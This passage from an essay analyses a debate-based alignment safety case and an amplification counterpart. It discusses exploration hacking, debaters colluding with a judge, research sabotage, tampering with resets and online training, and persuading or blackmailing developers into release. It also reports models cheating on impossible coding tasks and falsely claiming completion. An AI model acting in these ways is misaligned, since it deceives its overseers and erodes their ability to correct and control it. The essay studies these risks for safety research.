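The argument covers only the agent, not the oracle, which is the copy that talks to people every day and has the best chance of corrupting their values. Buhl and colleagues say that the oracle needs a separate argument, which would have to address the risk of the oracle persuading or blackmailing the developers, but they don't write one. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, such as the choice between two transit designs.

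### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Debaters are in a *global* equilibrium if neither could do better by switching to any other policy, and in a *local* one if neither gains from a small change. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that suitable debaters of realistic size exist. They would then check that further training brings little improvement, which suggests a local equilibrium. The step from local to global equilibrium has the least support. Algorithms can quickly solve games of a related kind if the whole game fits in a table, but debate is far too large for that. Training might also get stuck at a poor local equilibrium, or take impractically long because a model has to turn what it knows from experience into explicit arguments. This worry is reasonable, since Guan and Hou's small models never learned to play prover-estimator debate well.

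Buhl and colleagues consider *exploration hacking* the main danger, though they call this "mostly a hunch". *Exploration Hacking* (2026) defines it as an agent strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward, but only if the model tries that behaviour. Suppose Bob knows a strong objection to one of Alice's arguments and would rather people didn't learn of it. If he used it in 1 debate in 100, 10,000 training debates would contain about 100 examples to reinforce. If he used it in 1 debate in a million, there would be a 99 per cent chance that it never appeared in those 10,000 debates. In both cases the rewards would eventually level off, so the developers might think training had finished.

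The safety case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to get one. Buhl and colleagues suggest several approaches:

- Train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Take many attempts from a trusted model, keep the best, and use the result to estimate what exploration should have found.
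- Freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing her best.
- Build models that hack exploration on purpose, and test which countermeasures work on them.

The test with a frozen Alice depends on Bob making a real effort, but he might also prefer to keep the secret. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect developers to need new methods for looking inside models.

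This approach is appealing because developers only have to ask whether the model could have earned more reward, without having to define or detect a hidden plan. One author used this to answer a worry about collusion. If Bob deliberately ignores a flaw in Alice's argument, he gives up reward he could have won by pointing it out, so a good exploration guarantee would reveal the problem.

When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, one commenter objected that it moves most of the alignment problem into the guarantee. For example, an AI might know a 20-letter password that people could check but, with about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, could never find by trial and error. A fully general guarantee would have to ensure that the AI reveals it anyway. The commenter argued that finding a way to make an AI reveal everything people can verify would be nearly as hard as finding a way to align it, but that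 handling some cases, at some levels of capability, seemed very doable. Honest debaters also face an exponentially large tree of arguments and will probably keep improving with more training, so developers would need some way to decide when they are good enough.

Another difficulty matters more for value corruption. *Exploration Hacking* distinguishes a model that avoids high rewards from one that earns nearly the highest possible reward with a strategy that suits its own preferences and goes against the developers' intent. The second model loses almost no reward, so a guarantee about lost reward wouldn't rule it out. Alice is like the second model when she picks the interviews with motorists over the contractors' records.

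### Whether the equilibrium gives correct answers

Buhl and colleagues compare the system's answers with those of the full computation M, in which simulated humans judge every branch. They need to show that debate gives the same answers as a slightly altered M, and that a slightly altered M is usually right.

The protocol theorems support the comparison with M. This support has grown since May 2025, when prover-estimator debate was still unpublished. Irving has since explained that the theorem relies on Alice and Bob having similar abilities, for instance because they are the same model. If Alice is much stronger, she may find arguments that Bob can't defend against. This requirement is in tension with another, because two copies of a model are also more likely to share an interest in how the judge's sympathies change.

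The theorems don't show that M is right. Buhl and colleagues divide that question into three parts:

| What M needs | Support they propose | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| A tree of arguments tends to find the truth | Theoretical arguments | Some truths rest on experience that nobody can put into steps, and a term can change its meaning between branches |
| The simulated judges are accurate | Trial debates, comparisons with known answers, and tests of whether the judge model could deceive | Results from mathematics may not carry over, and people may have biases nobody has noticed |
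| Small changes don't overturn the answer | None yet | Many useful questions may be unstable |

For example, the term "reliable" might shift from meaning "rarely cancelled" in one branch of the transit debate to "rarely late" in another. Each leaf judge would see a true statement, but the conclusion would not follow. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate has no step that does. Instability is less dangerous, because the protocol gives no answer when it occurs.

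The claim about judges is that human judgements are close to the truth and that the judge model simulates them closely. On the second point, Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps together with the debaters. They hope to show through testing that it isn't capable of this. Even if they succeed, the judge could still be fooled. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice against a frozen judge in their 2026 experiments, Alice learned to write solutions that fooled it, although the judge had no hidden aims.

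The sketch's four authors chose AI research partly because they expected moral and emotional bias to matter less there. A later paper by Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the four, makes that choice look less safe. They argue that research on AI alignment contains many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model implies about a stronger one. In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a mistaken conclusion might lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, but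 Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become harder to catch as the tasks get harder.

### Honesty after training

A model that answers correctly during training might stop once the company deploys it, either because the questions are different or because it was only pretending. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues propose *online training*, in which debate continues to score every answer the oracle gives and every action the agent takes. After every k steps, the developers update the model using the same reward as before, so the model faces the same incentives in use as it did in training.

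As a further check on the agent's final paper, the developers train another version of the model to debate whether the paper contains untrue claims. They run that debate n times and use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition removes random mistakes, but a paper that exploits a weakness in the simulated judge might pass all n debates. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that a paper could mislead readers without containing a false statement.

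To support the third key claim, a developer would have to show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model, which seems manageable. Online training is much less useful against value corruption, because it corrects the model and not the people. If months of slanted papers gradually change what the researchers approve of, the human judgements that the developers collect for the next update will change too, and even accurate training will teach the model values that it has already altered.

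### A setting that tolerates mistakes

The fourth claim requires a *low-stakes* setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Christiano proposed the definition. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions between updates. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system is then at most on the order of

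ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of about ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term is the loss from the system changing before the next update, which shrinks as T grows, and the second is the constant loss from errors that debate misses. If k is 100, ε′ is 0.01 and ρ is 1, the first term is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million, when missed errors account for half of the average loss.

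Buhl and colleagues apply this to *research sabotage*, in which the agent produces a false paper. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. Suppose a 12-hour run contains 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad. The chance of at least Z bad actions is about 1 in 5 million if Z is 30, but about 8 per cent if Z is 15. So the result depends heavily on Z, which the developer has to estimate by imagining what an attacker would do.

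Independence is also a generous assumption. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth can have the same average error rate as one whose errors are independent. Updates during the run would limit the damage, as long as debate detects the bad actions. Other defeaters include an agent that learns more harmful actions through online training, an agent that interferes with the reset, and copies that settle on the same plan without communicating because they think alike.

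A sceptical commenter expected the debaters, the simulated judge or all three together to talk someone into releasing them. One author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch. They said they should have emphasised more that the system might persuade somebody or tamper with its own online training, so that the company wouldn't keep the arrangement in place. They had treated the claim as a stopgap because they eventually want an argument for high-stakes settings.

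Value corruption threatens even an argument about AI research, because the limits on what the agent can do depend on developers continuing to want them. If conversations with the oracle slowly convince developers that the reset is a nuisance, a single decision may do far more harm than ρ allowed for.

The third and fourth claims fail as written in a high-stakes setting, because one bad action could cause a disaster before the next update. Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas, such as applying debate to many candidate actions before the system takes one. They also think people may make fewer mistakes about the most serious matters, in which case the errors debate misses would mostly be harmless. This is less convincing for value corruption, because a person whose values have changed may not recognise a serious matter as serious.

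### Questions that no judge has met before

Wei Dai asked in the comments whether debate might push the simulated humans *out of distribution*, into questions unlike any in their training, so that they stop resembling people. Another commenter replied that the sketch already keeps the questions in use similar to those in training, and that online training could include the judges. Dai also worried about the real people. While the debaters are still learning, one might ask a person a question unlike any they have considered. The person might answer in confusion, need a long time to think, or fall for an input that works like a jailbreak on a model. More training data wouldn't help in that case, because the data would contain the confused answers.

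Dai thinks philosophy is how people generally deal with unfamiliar kinds of question, and that it is slow. He also thinks its results depend on the path taken, because people accept mistaken ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He hoped that humanity could still make progress if left alone, but doubted that the process could survive much pressure from a system optimising for something else.

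Irving broadly agreed with the concern and offered two ways to reduce it. When a debate moves too far from the questions people normally handle well, the protocol could report that it is uncertain. He and Hilton developed this idea into their work on systematic error. Researchers could also formalise part of a subject, check the rules on familiar cases, and then rely on code or proofs for harder ones. Irving admitted that if people most need advice on questions that are too unfamiliar, the protocol won't be competitive with less cautious systems.

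Dai didn't see how anyone could quickly become confident in a formalisation. Proposals in decision theory and in Solomonoff induction (a formal ideal of learning from evidence) had looked right at first but turned out to have flaws. Irving replied that Newtonian physics is also wrong but remains useful across a huge range. Dai asked what would happen if an AI had to use it for every question in physics, especially with adversaries around. Irving answered that physicists know the energies and lengths at which they have tested the theory. Debaters could argue that a question falls outside that range even if no judge could follow the better theory. People would get no answer to such questions, which limits what the system can do for them. Irving thought this might be acceptable unless success depends on having the better theory, for instance in a contest between AIs. He wasn't confident, but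 he considered the worst case less likely than Dai did.

His comparison works best where people can recognise the limits of what they know. Decision theorists, for example, have puzzles that show where their older theories fail. But a judge whose sympathies have shifted from bus passengers to motorists gets no such warning, because the new judgement feels as ordinary as the old one.

Another commenter thought Dai was combining two problems. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and these already cause trouble for debate in technical subjects, well before philosophy. Other questions have no true answer, so people have to deliberate about what they want, and the commenter put ethics and decision theory in this group. The commenter agreed that choosing the wrong way to deliberate could waste most of the value of the future, but considered that choice entirely separate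 from making debate work.

The separation is reasonable for the sketch, which leaves out value judgements. It is much harder to maintain for the transit tree, where the judge decides how much a bus passenger's time matters. A developer who chooses that judge and what the judge may read before answering has already chosen a way to deliberate.

### Safety cases since 2025

Buhl and colleagues posted their sketch on 6 May 2025 and last revised it two days later. They suggest combining it with other kinds of evidence. UK AISI's research agenda likewise treats theorems about training as one part of a safety case, alongside tests of behaviour and studies of what happens inside the model. Combining evidence adds less when the pieces share an assumption. For example, three cost estimates that rely on the same inflation forecast can all be wrong for the same reason.

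*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a newer safety case, contains a concrete example of this problem. It relies on control measures and on evidence that a system lacks dangerous abilities, not on debate, but two claims in its list of defeaters depend on the same indirect evaluation method instead of separate tests. It treats open defeaters as places that need more evidence, not as proof that the case will fail.

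*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to present one after development to justify deployment. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, which predates any such system and was used to choose research projects. But the sketch started from an error rate, and one that started from a list of hazards might have given more attention to the oracle's effect on the people who use it.

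### The same exercise for amplification

The arguments for amplification fit the same format. Below, "proved" means a mathematical argument for the premise exists, "tested" means experiments bear on it, "assumed" means its support is mostly informal, and "disputed" means researchers have given serious reasons to doubt it.

| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person being imitated answers simple questions soundly | Assumed | Developers can test samples, but not every question a tree might ask |
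| 2. People can split the questions that matter | Disputed | Ought's relay mostly failed, and the million-step puzzle came with its steps already divided |
| 3. Sound subanswers lead to a sound answer | Disputed | Christiano's two innocent questions are a counterexample |
| 4. Judges ask only safe subquestions | Assumed | Nobody has a satisfactory measure of which questions are safe |
| 5. If 1, 3 and 4 hold without exception, every answer in a finite tree is sound | Proved | Induction on the depth of the tree |
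| 6. Some questions are too simple to carry an attack but rich enough to rebuild every skill the tree needs | Disputed | Dai doubts that the skill of helping people survives the splitting |
| 7. The output remains acceptable when a few judges fail | Assumed | Calculations exist for simple voting rules, not for judges who exchange free text |
| 8. A model can learn the tree's answers | Tested | It worked on five toy problems |
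| 9. The model judge matches the person on every input it receives | Tested | Results for general models are discouraging, and direct imitations may do better |
| 10. The trained model behaves the same way in use | Assumed | Online training might help in a low-stakes setting |
| 11. An output that harmed no judge won't harm its reader | Assumed | Readers see the whole text and are never reset |

Only one premise is proved, and it describes only what follows from three of the others. Roughly the first seven premises and the last address Irving's question of whether every slightly altered version of the full computation is safe. Premises 8, 9 and 10 address his question of whether training produces one of those versions.

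The safety argument depends more on premise 3 here than it does on the equivalent premise in debate. Debate rewards Bob for finding a bad subanswer, and the theorems describe when that incentive is strong enough. In an amplification tree, nobody is rewarded for exposing a mistake, so the judges have to care enough to notice it. They could hold debates within the tree, but the safety argument would then need the premises about debate as well.

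Amplification is less vulnerable to exploration hacking than debate is. In the basic form of distillation, the developer shows the model the answer it should have given, so the model doesn't have to discover a good answer before training can reinforce it. The problem returns if developers use reinforcement learning to improve on those answers. Even a model that copies every training example could behave differently once deployed, so the safety case still needs premise 10.

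Researchers could test several of the assumed premises with existing models and volunteers. Premise 11 would take the longest, because they would have to follow readers through months of outputs and compare what the readers value at the end with what they would have accepted at the start. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues fall far short of this, because they mostly measured the effect of a single conversation.
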